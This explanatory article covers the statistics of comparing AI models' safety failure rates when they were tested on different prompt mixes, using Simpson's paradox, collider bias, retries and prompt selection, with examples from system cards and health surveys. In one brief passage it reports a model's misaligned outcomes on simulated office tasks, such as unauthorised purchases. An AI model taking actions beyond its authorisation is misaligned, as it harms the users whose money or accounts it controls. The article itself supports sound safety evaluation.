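# Comparing the safety rates of AI models tested on different prompts

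## What a safety rate is made of

A safety rate is a percentage that summarises how an AI model behaved in a test. Testers assemble a set of prompts, the inputs a model receives from a user or another program. The model responds to each prompt, and a grader, which may be a person or a program, labels each response safe or unsafe. The model's failure rate is the share of responses labelled unsafe. Companies that build large language models publish safety rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, and readers use the rates to judge whether a new model is safer than its predecessor or a competitor's model. Many cards give the share of safe responses instead of the failure rate, so a "harmless response rate" of 99.64% is a failure rate of 0.36%.

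A safety rate depends as much on the prompts as on the model. Suppose a model almost never fails on blunt requests for harmful help but fails on one disguised request in five. Its failure rate can be anywhere from almost nothing to 20%, depending on the mix of requests the testers send. When two models are tested on different prompts, their rates can differ because of the models, the prompts, or both, and a reader cannot tell which from the percentages alone.

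### The failure probability of one prompt

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software ordinarily picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one attempt and harmful instructions on the next. The failure probability of prompt $x$, written $p_m(x)$, is the chance that model $m$ responds unsafely to it on one attempt. If three in a hundred attempts would fail over the long run, $p_m(x)=0.03$.

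Some tests remove the randomness by using greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. Each prompt then gets the same response every time, so $p_m(x)$ can only be 0 or 1, and this can change a model's score. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) compared greedy decoding with 50 random responses per prompt and found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 24.8% on one reasoning test with greedy decoding and 29.0% with random sampling. The paper's tests counted correct answers rather than safe ones, but a safety rate has the same structure.

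Harmful requests can have failure probabilities between 0 and 1. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful requests to two older Llama models and collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. Under most settings, about one in five responses was unsafe on average. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, left that average nearly unchanged until the highest temperatures. Meanwhile, the failure probability fell for many individual requests and rose from practically zero to a small value for others.

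So "model $m$" has to mean a model and its settings, including any standing instructions from the company that runs it. When OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated office tasks, 18.8% of runs ended in a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The figure was 8.0% when the testers gave the model a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

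### The failure rate as an average

A prompt mix is the distribution of prompts that a model receives, in a test or in use: which prompts occur, and in what shares. Write $D$ for a mix and $D(x)$ for the share of prompt $x$ in it. The failure rate of model $m$ on that mix is

$$R_m(D)=\sum_x D(x)\,p_m(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[p_m(x)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expectation, the long-run average of a random quantity. Here it is the average failure probability of prompts drawn repeatedly at random from $D$, so common prompts count more than rare ones.

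A model might fail with probability 0.01 on every blunt request and 0.20 on every disguised one. On a mix of 90% blunt and 10% disguised requests, its failure rate would be $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.20=0.029$, or 29 expected failures per thousand prompts. On an equal mix, the same model's failure rate would be $0.5\times0.01+0.5\times0.20=0.105$, or 105 per thousand.

The calculation also uses conditioning, which means looking only at prompts that share some feature. This model's conditional failure rates are 0.20 for disguised requests and 0.01 for blunt ones. The overall rate is always the average of such conditional rates, weighted by each feature's share of the prompts. Real disguised requests vary in difficulty, unlike those in the example, so a conditional rate is itself an average over whichever prompts with that feature are in the mix.

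OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports one model's results, on one metric, for an older set of prompts and a newer set that OpenAI made harder on purpose. The failure rate on requests for help with violent wrongdoing was zero on the older set and 6.7% on the newer. For non-violent wrongdoing, it rose from zero to 17.4%. Looking at one category at a time did little to make the figures comparable, because the prompts in each category had changed, and the newer set consists largely of conversations with several rounds. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) shows a similar spread within a single table. The violation rate is 0.00 on plain harmful requests in chat and 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the version of the model, when the user adds a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's training to refuse). It is 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks that a model carries out with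 software tools.

Probabilities this close to zero are awkward to compare by subtraction, and statisticians often move them to another scale. The odds of a failure are $p/(1-p)$, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative log-odds: about −4.60 for 0.01 and −1.39 for 0.20. Disguising a request therefore raised the log-odds in the example by about 3.2. Apply the same increase to a second model that fails on one blunt request in a thousand, and its failure probability on disguised requests comes out at about 2.4%. One model has gone up by 19 percentage points and the other by a little over 2, yet on the log-odds scale the step is identical. The scale has no top or bottom, so adding any amount to the log-odds still gives a probability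 between 0 and 1. That is why many statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes add up their effects there. (A probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds and no place on the scale.)

### Where unequal prompt mixes come from

User traffic is the most obvious source of differences in prompts. People use each company's products for different things, and how they use a single product changes over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases of OpenAI models. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 wrote the next response in conversations from GPT-5.2's period of service and in conversations from its own. The model and testing environment stayed the same, so only the prompts differed. For the kind of misbehaviour most sensitive to this change, the two rates differed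 by a factor of about 2.5. Rates also often varied more within one model's period of service than between one model and the next, but OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions in the same weeks, so changes in user traffic may not explain all of that variation. The data cover one company's chat product over eight months, and the gap between two companies' users could well be larger.

Most published rates come from test sets rather than traffic, and each developer mostly builds its own sets. xAI bases its chat figures on its own refusal dataset, Anthropic bases its standard figures on about 6,000 handwritten prompts, and OpenAI bases its figures on conversations picked from its users' traffic. If one company reports a failure rate of 0.00 and another reports 0.36%, the difference may come entirely from their test sets.

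Testers also write or select prompts because they defeat a particular model. OpenAI built its main set of hard conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, it used attacker models instructed to break past GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these than the new model did, which OpenAI calls expected because the prompts were aimed at earlier models. Some of the gap must therefore come from how the prompts were found. The new model had also trained against the same attackers. To limit this problem, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

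Test sets also change between releases, usually because they have become too easy for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the company's standard set as saturated, meaning that recent models score almost perfectly on it and it no longer registers small changes. OpenAI announced that it would soon publish results only for the harder set, on which it expected lower scores. Tests can also change because threats do. Anthropic updated the tooling behind its tests of longer conversations for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) for this reason. A reader who follows one company's cards from year to year is therefore probably comparing later models on harder prompts with earlier models on easier ones.

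Anthropic's system cards allow a rough estimate of how much changing the prompts matters. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a harmless response rate of 99.78% on clearly forbidden requests at its 2025 launch, a failure rate of 0.22%. In the February 2026 system card for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives Opus 4.5 a rate of 99.69%, or 0.31% failures, and attributes such shifts in older models' results to new prompts and languages in the test. Opus 4.6 had a failure rate of 0.36%. The two models' launch figures differ by 0.14 percentage points, but the gap on shared prompts is 0.05, about the size of the margins of error that Anthropic prints. Roughly two-thirds of the apparent deterioration came from the change in the older model's figure when the test changed. The absolute numbers are tiny, and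 a little of the shift may be chance. Larger changes to a test can even reverse the order of two models.

Anthropic made the rates within its own table comparable by running the older models again on the new prompts. It did the same six months earlier in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, after widening the test to more policy areas and replacing a few prompts. The rates were 1.24% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 2.73% for Claude Opus 4, both in English only.

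Prompts labelled "harder" can raise one model's failure rate and lower another's. For the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic also generated a large experimental set of harmful requests, reworded to hide their intent. Opus 4.6 failed on 0.82% of these, compared with 0.36% on the standard test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate dropped from 2.05% on the standard test to 1.60%. The experimental set was only in English, which was Sonnet 4.5's best language. Sonnet 4.5 had failed 1.40% of the time on the English part of the standard test, so the experimental prompts were slightly harder for it than the standard English ones. The experimental set also left out a category on high-yield explosives.

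In an adaptive test, the prompts depend partly on the model's own responses. OpenAI runs attackers that probe a model over several turns and change their approach based on its answers. Two models that start from the same opening message soon face different conversations, so a shared list of starting points doesn't give them the same mix of prompts. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic had an auditor program conduct 1,160 simulated conversations with each of three models, starting from 290 written scenarios. Anthropic advises readers not to rely on the absolute scores, because the choice of scenarios heavily influences them, but considers the relative scores interpretable.

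### The observed rate and its target

A published failure rate is the number of unsafe responses out of the total tested. It is true of those responses, but it is only an estimate of how the model behaves on prompts of that kind in general, which is what readers want to know. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand, or target quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one are alive after three years. Those percentages are facts about the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better concerns patients outside it and needs further support.

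Part of the distance between estimate and target is chance. Suppose testers draw $n$ prompts independently from the mix $D$ and collect $k$ responses to each. Zhang and colleagues show that the observed rate then equals the target $R$ on average, with variance

$$\frac{R-R^2-\sigma^2}{nk}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $p_m(x)$ across prompts, a measure of how unequal in difficulty they are. The left-hand term comes from luck in the individual responses, and more responses per prompt shrink it. The right-hand term comes from luck in which prompts the testers drew, and only more prompts help. With 1,000 prompts, a true rate of 10% and $\sigma=0.2$, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.95 percentage points for one response per prompt and 0.67 for ten. No number of further responses would bring it below 0.63.

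The formula assumes that the prompts came from the mix of interest. If they came from a different mix, collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the mismatch, and the printed margin of error doesn't account for it. The choice of prompts is therefore the first thing that determines what the safety rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to specify a distribution over the harmful requests that matter to them, the conditions of the test, and a definition of failure.

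Definitions of failure vary. OpenAI usually checks whether the last response in a conversation breaks its policies, but in its simulated conversations about mental health it checks every message from the model. Many studies of jailbreaks count any compliance with a "harmful" prompt as a failure, which works only if the prompts are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 prompts from one such study, in which models had failed on 31% to 52% of the prompts without any jailbreak. They found a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. Graders can also misapply the definition, which adds further error.

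The target also depends on the number of attempts. $p_m(x)$ refers to a single attempt, but some testers try each prompt many times and record a failure if any response is unsafe. A prompt that fails with probability 0.01 on each attempt will fail at least once in 392 independent attempts with probability 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one method's published attack success rate was based on 392 responses per prompt and the rival method's on one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

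## Raw differences and differences with the prompt held fixed

Let $Y$ equal 1 when the grader labels a response unsafe and 0 otherwise, so that a model's failure rate is the average of $Y$ over its responses. Two models, A and B, receive prompts from their own mixes, $D_A$ and $D_B$. Subtracting one failure rate from the other gives the raw difference:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid B]=R_A(D_A)-R_B(D_B).$$

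The vertical bar means "given", so $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A]$ is the average of $Y$ among A's responses. Both the model and the mix of prompts change between the two terms.

Testers often record something about each prompt, such as its topic, its language or whether it contains a jailbreak. Write $z$ for these recorded features. The conditional difference compares the models only on prompts that share them:

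$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A,z]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid B,z].$$

There is one conditional difference for each value of $z$, so a record that sorts prompts only into ordinary and adversarial ones yields two.

The partial effect, $p_A(x)-p_B(x)$, is the change in the chance of an unsafe response to the same prompt $x$ when A replaces B. Testers can measure it by sending $x$ to both models many times. If only A received $x$, the data contain information about $p_A(x)$ but not about $p_B(x)$.

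A little algebra connects these quantities. Write $D_A(x\mid z)$ for the share of prompt $x$ among A's prompts with features $z$. Adding and subtracting the failure rate that B would have on A's prompts splits the conditional difference into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_x D_A(x\mid z)\,[p_A(x)-p_B(x)]}_{\text{average partial effect}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_x [D_A(x\mid z)-D_B(x\mid z)]\,p_B(x)}_{\text{difference in prompts}}.$$

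Leaving out $z$ gives the same split for the raw difference.

The conditional difference therefore equals the average partial effect on A's prompts when the "difference in prompts" part is zero. This happens if, among prompts with features $z$, both models received the same distribution of prompts, or if B fails equally often on all of them. The conditional difference equals the partial effect on each prompt only if that effect is the same throughout the group. The same is true of the raw difference, except that the conditions must hold across the whole mix of prompts. The raw difference, the conditional difference and the partial effect are all equal when both models receive the same mix and changing the model has the same effect on every prompt.

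### A safer model with a higher failure rate

Suppose that A fails on 1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of adversarial ones, such as jailbreaks. B fails on 2% and 30%. Half of A's prompts are adversarial, but only a tenth of B's are. With a thousand prompts each, the expected counts are:

| Prompts | A: failures / prompts | A: failure rate | B: failures / prompts | B: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
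| Ordinary | 5 / 500 | 1% | 18 / 900 | 2% |
| Adversarial | 100 / 500 | 20% | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| All | 105 / 1,000 | 10.5% | 48 / 1,000 | 4.8% |

A is safer than B on both kinds of prompt, by 1 percentage point on one and 10 on the other, yet its overall failure rate is more than twice B's. We assume for now that all prompts of one kind are equally difficult, so the conditional differences are also partial effects. B would have a failure rate of 16.0% on A's prompts, which is 11.2 points higher than its 4.8% on its own prompts. A's failure rate on A's prompts is 5.5 points lower than B's would be. The raw difference of 5.7 points is the sum of these two effects, +11.2 and −5.5.

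A's advantage also depends on whose prompts one uses. On B's mix, A would have a failure rate of 2.9%, which is only 1.9 points below B's. (A standardised rate settles this by fixing one reference mix for both models.)

An overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates for each kind of prompt, so it must lie between them. A's can be anything from 1% to 20%, and B's anything from 2% to 30%. Because these ranges overlap, the mix of prompts can make A's overall rate higher than B's. B's mix gives it an overall rate of 4.8%. A would match that if a fifth of its prompts were adversarial, and would look worse than B with any larger share. If A had failed on 1% of ordinary prompts and 1.5% of adversarial ones, no mix could have reversed the order.

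The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) adds that a reversal requires the feature dividing the data to be related both to the groups being compared and to the outcome. Here, adversarial prompts go disproportionately to A and also draw more failures. Giving both models the same share of adversarial prompts rules out a reversal. The article cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed one. But prompt mixes are not random. Testers who fill a set with jailbreaks choose prompts that strongly affect the failure rate, and they may well choose far more of them for one model than for another.

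Giving both models the same mix of prompts guarantees less in log-odds than in percentage points. If both received half ordinary and half adversarial prompts, the gap between their overall failure rates would be 5.5 points, midway between the gaps of 1 and 10. In log-odds, A is lower than B by 0.70 on ordinary prompts and 0.54 on adversarial ones, but by only 0.48 overall, which is less than the gap on either kind of prompt. Pooled and split results can therefore disagree in log-odds even when nothing is wrong with the prompts.

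The conditional differences in the table can mislead about the models because the prompts may also differ in unrecorded ways. Suppose the adversarial prompts came in two unrecorded strengths, and both models fail on 10% of the mild ones and 40% of the strong ones. Suppose also that two-thirds of A's adversarial prompts were mild and two-thirds of B's were strong. A would then fail on 20% of its adversarial prompts and B on 30%, as in the table, even though the partial effect is zero for every adversarial prompt. A could even be the worse model. If it failed on 11% of mild prompts and 41% of strong ones, and 70% of its adversarial prompts were mild, its rate would still be 20%. Unrecorded differences among the ordinary prompts could produce the 1% and 2% rates in the same way.

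A conditional difference therefore describes the results on prompts that share a label. Reading it as an average partial effect requires reason to think that A's and B's prompts with that label were equally difficult. Drawing both sets at random from a common pool would support that assumption, but unrecorded differences in difficulty would undermine it.

### From Yule and Simpson to the present

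Statisticians call the reversal in the table Simpson's paradox, after the British statistician Edward Simpson, who discussed the problem in a 1951 paper. Karl Pearson and colleagues had mentioned a similar effect in 1899, and Udny Yule had in 1903. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) reports that Simpson, Pearson and Yule all described associations that disappear when groups are combined but do not reverse. Cohen and Nagel published a full reversal in 1934, as an exercise for logic students. Colin Blyth was the first to call it a paradox, in 1972.

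Simpson's own example has 52 patients. Half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the untreated ones, so the treatment looks useless. But among men, 8 of 13 treated patients recovered (62%), compared with 4 of 7 untreated ones (57%). Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients recovered (44%), compared with 2 of 5 untreated ones (40%). Women recovered less often whether or not they were treated, and most of the treated patients were women while most of the untreated were men. Simpson thought it sensible to rely on the separate figures for men and women. The numbers are far too small to show that a real treatment works, but he was making a point about arithmetic.

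Australian health statistics contain a large real case. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Health Survey* (2006) interviewed 10,439 Indigenous Australians in 2004–05, and 12% reported a long-term heart or circulatory disease. The figure for all Australians was 18%, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Cardiovascular Disease in Australia* (2006). On these figures alone, Indigenous Australians seem to have had healthier hearts. The survey's results by age point the other way:

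| Age | Share of Indigenous population | Share of non-Indigenous population | Indigenous people reporting disease | Non-Indigenous people reporting disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 38% | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| 15–24 | 19% | 14% | 3% | 3% |
| 25–34 | 15% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| 35–44 | 12% | 15% | 21% | 12% |
| 45–54 | 8% | 14% | 31% | 22% |
| 55 and over | 7% | 23% | 54% | 48% |

Indigenous Australians had the higher rate of circulatory disease in every age group except 15–24, where the rounded figures are equal. But their median age was about 21, compared with 36 for non-Indigenous Australians, and circulatory disease mostly affects older people. Weighting each age group's rate by the Bureau's population count gives overall rates of 11.9% for Indigenous and 17.9% for non-Indigenous Australians, so the difference in ages is enough to produce the reversal. When the Bureau adjusted both populations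 to a common age structure, the rates became 22% for Indigenous and 17% for non-Indigenous Australians.

These figures come from what people told interviewers, so they leave out disease that no doctor or nurse had diagnosed. The comparison within age groups is also only descriptive, because splitting by age doesn't hold income fixed. The Bureau notes that Australians in lower socioeconomic groups are at greater risk of cardiovascular disease.

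A later round of the survey suggests that the same problem can affect comparisons over time. In 2022–23, 14% of Indigenous participants reported circulatory disease, as did 49% of those aged 55 and over, according to the Australian information service HealthInfoNet. Since 2004–05, the overall rate had risen by 2 percentage points, while the rate in the oldest group had fallen by 5. An ageing population could explain these opposite trends, though rates at other ages may have changed too.

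### Which comparison answers the question

Pearl says students quickly get used to the arithmetic of the reversal, in which combining ratios can change how they rank. He thinks the result is shocking because people read the figures causally, and no drug could harm both men and women yet help people in general.

One of his theorems supports that intuition. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup, it also makes it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The same holds for making an outcome less likely. If the table's conditional differences are partial effects, an operator who replaces B with A and keeps receiving the same prompts will see fewer failures, whatever the share of adversarial prompts. On B's mix, the failure rate would fall from 4.8% to 2.9%. The operator can therefore choose A without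 knowing in advance which prompts will be adversarial.

The condition about subgroup sizes matters because the same numbers can justify opposite decisions, as Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed in 1981 with two examples. In one, the subgroups were men and women, and the figures for each gender gave the right answer because a medical treatment doesn't affect a patient's gender. In the other, the data described plants, with colour in place of the treatment and height in place of gender. The combined figures gave the right answer there because a plant's colour affected its height.

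The same table could also describe a case in which the same people bring the same opening questions to both models, and "ordinary" and "adversarial" refer to the last prompt in each conversation. A refuses so curtly that half of its users try a jailbreak. B explains its refusals, and only a tenth of its users do. In this case, A causes its extra adversarial prompts. An operator who looked only at the split figures would choose A, but replacing B with A would raise the failure rate from 4.8% to 10.5%.

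Nothing in the table distinguishes these two stories. Pearl's method for choosing between the pooled and split figures starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some paths between the model and the failure begin with an arrow pointing into the model. For example, the kind of user may determine both which model receives a prompt and how adversarial that prompt is. Such paths create an association that isn't an effect of the model. Pearl's back-door criterion says to split the data by a feature if it blocks all of these paths and the model doesn't influence it. The kind of prompt meets this test in the original story but fails it in the story about curt refusals. (Choosing among many recorded features is harder and is a subject of its own.)

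Sometimes a feature blocks only some of the paths, and then neither the pooled nor the split figures give the right answer. The unrecorded strength of the jailbreaks causes this problem. Splitting the data further can also reverse a result repeatedly. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall than those who don't, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income. An analyst who doesn't know what causes what can't tell when to stop splitting.

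*Simpson's Paradox* (2021), a paper with the same main title as the encyclopedia article, disputes parts of this account. It objects that the literature contains no known example in which both the pooled and the split figures are wrong. Such examples are easy to construct, as the mild and strong jailbreaks show, so the objection is better taken as a remark about published cases. The paper also argues that Pearl overlooks cases in which both sets of figures are correct, depending on the context. This complaint is fair if people ask different questions of the same data. Pearl takes the correct answer to be the effect of the treatment, and a given story has only one such effect, but people who read safety rates often want to know something else.

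Scholars also disagree about whether the paradox is about causes at all. Dong, Cai and Zhao accept Pearl's distinction between the arithmetic reversal and the paradox, but find it "somewhat ad hoc" to stipulate that the paradox must be causal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aris Spanos attributes the paradox to a misspecified statistical model, which can produce misleading associations that vanish once the analyst adds the right variables. On either view, the operator still can't choose an AI model from the table alone, because the choice depends on whether changing the model would change the prompts.

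### What the raw difference is good for

The raw difference correctly compares how many failures each service produced per prompt. If A and B are in public use and the table describes their actual traffic, A's service gave 105 unsafe responses per thousand prompts and B's gave 48, whether the models or the users are responsible. A company that has people review every unsafe response needs more than twice as many reviewers per prompt for A. The total number of unsafe responses also depends on volume. With 200,000 prompts a day for A and a million for B, A would produce 21,000 unsafe responses a day and B 48,000.

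Adjusting the rates would be a mistake for planning of this kind, because a health service has to treat the population it actually has. The Australian Bureau of Statistics estimated that about 56,000 Indigenous Australians had circulatory disease in 2004–05. Applying the age-adjusted rate of 22% to the actual population would give about 104,000, nearly twice the number who reported the disease. The adjusted rate is still useful for comparing the two populations.

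Raw rates can also serve as forecasts. If neither the models nor their users change, next month's failure rates should be close to this month's. That assumption can fail quickly, as the shifts in ChatGPT traffic described earlier show.

A regulator may want the raw difference for another reason. Companies influence their prompt mixes through age limits, identity checks and the uses they advertise. If the regulator wants to know which service exposes the public to more unsafe responses per prompt, removing the effect of the mix would remove part of what the regulator wants to measure. But the regulator can't tell from the raw difference whether B's company would have fewer failures if it switched to A.

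All of these uses need rates from real traffic or a representative sample of it. When the prompts come from two companies' test sets, only the testers received the unsafe responses, and the raw difference depends on the mix of prompts they chose.

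## Which differences between prompts to adjust for

Suppose two chat services log each prompt's topic and whether it follows a refusal. Adjusting for topic usually makes the comparison between their models fairer, but adjusting for whether a prompt follows a refusal can make it less fair, because each model's own behaviour determines which prompts those are.

### Before and after the first response

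The topic of an opening request, its language and what the user asks for are all fixed before the model produces a word. If these features differ between A's prompts and B's and affect the chance of failure, the analyst should adjust for them. The same goes for a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, when it comes from a business that builds its own product on the model. (Instructions from the company that runs the model count as part of the model, so adjusting for them would remove some of the difference between A and B.)

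Later user turns, retries after a refusal and the length of the conversation all depend partly on what the model wrote. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured part of this dependence in public logs of conversations with 15 models. The same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one, partly because of random sampling, so which of these requests were refused was close to random. Kireyev could make a precise estimate for 13 combinations of model and data source. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. One of those six, for GPT-3.5-turbo, was an 8-point increase with a very wide margin of error. Kireyev attributes the increase to persistent users retrying.

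These estimates count any further message, so they don't separate retries from changes of subject. They also assume that nothing missing from the data affects both the refusal and what the user does next. But Kireyev's choice of features follows the rule about timing. The analysis adjusts only for the content of the opening message and a score for how risky it looks, and it stops at the user's next message because the conversations have different histories after that.

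Responses other than refusals also shape later prompts. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals were about equally common among responses that users praised, responses they complained about and responses picked at random. Users mostly reacted to unsatisfactory answers. Some users praised the model to encourage it while they were trying to jailbreak it.

Whether a feature comes before the model's response is a good first test of whether to adjust for it, but the test has exceptions. People who have learned that model A refuses blunt requests may disguise even their opening message, so the disguise is partly a result of A's earlier refusals. A topic label can also depend on the response if the program that assigns it reads the whole conversation. For example, a vague question about chemistry might be labelled "weapons" only because the model answered it with instructions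 for a bomb. Labelling the opening message alone avoids this problem.

### Two ways that adjusting goes wrong

A causal diagram of the story about A's curt refusals, which led users to try jailbreaks, contains this path:

$$\text{model}\to\text{retry}\to\text{failure}.$$

An analyst who compares first requests only with first requests, and retries only with retries, leaves out the failures that occurred because model A's refusals led to retries.

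The other problem arises because users differ in persistence. Persistent users are more likely to retry, and they probably also write better jailbreaks:

$$\text{model}\to\text{retry}\leftarrow\text{persistence}\to\text{failure}.$$

Statisticians call the retry a collider because the user's first model and the user's persistence both affect whether it happens. Even if persistence is unrelated to which model a user started with, the two become associated among retries. Suppose a tenth of refused users are persistent and always retry. With either model, their retries draw an unsafe response 40% of the time, and other users' retries do so 10% of the time. If B explains its refusals so well that only persistent users retry, B gives unsafe responses to 40% of retries. If A refuses curtly and half of its refused users retry, only a fifth of those retries come from persistent users, and A gives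 unsafe responses to 16%. A looks 24 points safer on retries, although replacing one model with the other would not change the chance of an unsafe response to any of them.

Epidemiologists know this problem from the low birth-weight paradox. Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely than other babies to die in their first weeks. But *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* recounts Yerushalmy's finding that, among babies with a low birth weight, those of smokers died less often than those of non-smokers. If this difference were causal, smoking would protect small babies. Above about 3,000 grams, the smokers' babies did worse.

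*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for the usual explanation, which has the same diagram as the retries. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do malnutrition and birth defects, which can be far more dangerous. A smoker's baby may be small only because of the smoking, but a non-smoker's small baby must be small for some other reason, which may be one of these. Smokers' small babies correspond to A's retries, many of which come from ordinary users, and non-smokers' small babies correspond to B's.

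Basso and Wilcox (2009), in *Intersecting Birth Weight-specific Mortality Curves*, showed that unmeasured factors of this kind can in principle explain the whole paradox, but not that they do. The same crossover appears between twins and single babies, and between babies whose mothers have high blood pressure and other babies. A rival account changes the denominator, dividing the deaths at each stage of pregnancy by all the fetuses still at risk at that stage, not just by the babies born then. On either account, deaths among small babies alone are a poor guide to the effects of smoking.

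Researchers nevertheless often made such comparisons. VanderWeele, Mumford and Schisterman (2012), in *Conditioning on intermediates in perinatal epidemiology*, describe calculating separate associations for each birth weight or length of pregnancy as a common but criticized practice in the field. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, point out that the resulting estimates don't describe a causal relationship in any population, including the one the data came from. The same is true of the 24-point gap on retries. The model's effect is zero for persistent users, for other users and for any mixture of them, so the gap doesn't measure any of these effects.

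### Counting prompts and counting conversations

Retries can reverse a comparison even when there are no hidden differences between users. Suppose models A and B receive the same 1,000 first requests, all harmful, and either refuse or give an unsafe response. A gives an unsafe response to 10% of them, and half of the users it refuses retry once. B gives an unsafe response to 15%, and a tenth of the users it refuses retry once. With either model, 20% of retries get an unsafe response, and users who get an unsafe response don't retry.

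| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on first requests | 100 / 1,000 | 150 / 1,000 |
| Refused users who retry | 450 / 900 | 85 / 850 |
| Failures on retries | 90 / 450 | 17 / 85 |
| Failures per prompt | 190 / 1,450 = 13.1% | 167 / 1,085 = 15.4% |
| Failures per conversation | 190 / 1,000 = 19.0% | 167 / 1,000 = 16.7% |

A looks safer than B per prompt but less safe per conversation. A also looks safer when the prompts are split into first requests and retries, since it does better than B on first requests and as well on retries. But an operator who replaced B with A would get 23 more conversations per thousand with an unsafe response.

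The rate on first requests, 10% against 15%, compares only how safely the models respond to the same opening message. The rate per prompt is the share of all responses that are unsafe, which a reviewer could estimate by sampling responses at random from the logs. The rate per conversation is the share of users who end up with an unsafe response when the same people bring the same requests to each model. An operator choosing between the models for those users needs the rate per conversation, because it includes each model's effect on what users do next.

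The reversal depends on how many people retry. A would have fewer failed conversations than B if less than about 37% of its refused users tried again. If users could retry indefinitely, with the same chances each time, the rate per conversation would rise to 25.0% for A and 16.8% for B.

Retries can even lower a model's rate of unsafe responses per prompt while increasing their number. If only 5% of retries led to an unsafe response, A would produce about 122 unsafe responses in 1,450 prompts, or 8.4%. Without retries, its rate would be 10%, but it would produce about 22 fewer unsafe responses.

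Counting conversations also has weaknesses. A conversation with ten unsafe responses counts the same as a conversation with one. And if users retry by opening a new chat, the software logs each retry as a separate conversation, so the rate per conversation becomes the rate per prompt again. Counting by user over a fixed period solves the retry problem when the logs identify users.

Williams and colleagues sampled user turns, so a ten-turn conversation had ten times the weight of a one-turn conversation. Having the new model write only the next response shows how it responds at that point, but not whether it would have led to fewer retries. When they simulated several turns in early experiments, their forecasts didn't meaningfully improve.

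Dropping conversations because of what the model did can distort a comparison even more. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studied 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, after excluding those that ended in an immediate refusal with nothing further to analyse. That makes sense in a study of how longer exchanges go wrong, and most of the refusals were responses to invalid input. But in a comparison of A and B, the same rule would remove the 450 conversations in which A refused and the user gave up, and the 765 in which the same happened with B. B's failure rate in the remaining conversations would be 71.1%, about twice A's 34.5%, largely because the rule had discarded more of B's successful refusals.

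### Prompts selected because a model failed

When testers select prompts on which a model has already failed, the test set depends on that model's behaviour before the test starts. Suppose model A has a failure probability of 0.1 on each of 500 easier prompts and 0.5 on each of 500 harder ones, which gives a failure rate of 30% overall. The testers run A once on every prompt and keep those that draw an unsafe response, which will be about 50 of the easier prompts and 250 of the harder ones. If they then run A, or an identical model, on these 300 prompts, it will fail on about 5 of the easier ones and 125 of the harder ones, or 43% overall.

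A failed on all the selected prompts when the testers chose them, but it fails on far fewer when run on them again, though still at a higher rate than on the whole pool. A developer who tests a new model on its predecessor's recorded failures will therefore see an apparent improvement even if the two models are identical. The developer can avoid this by running the old model on those prompts again and comparing the new model with that result.

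Leaderboards have the opposite bias when they pick the model with the highest score and then report that same score, which is probably somewhat inflated by luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested a correction that splits each benchmark's tasks at random, chooses the winner on one half and scores it on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the correction removed most of the bias. Testers can do the same by collecting one set of responses to choose the prompts and another to compare the models.

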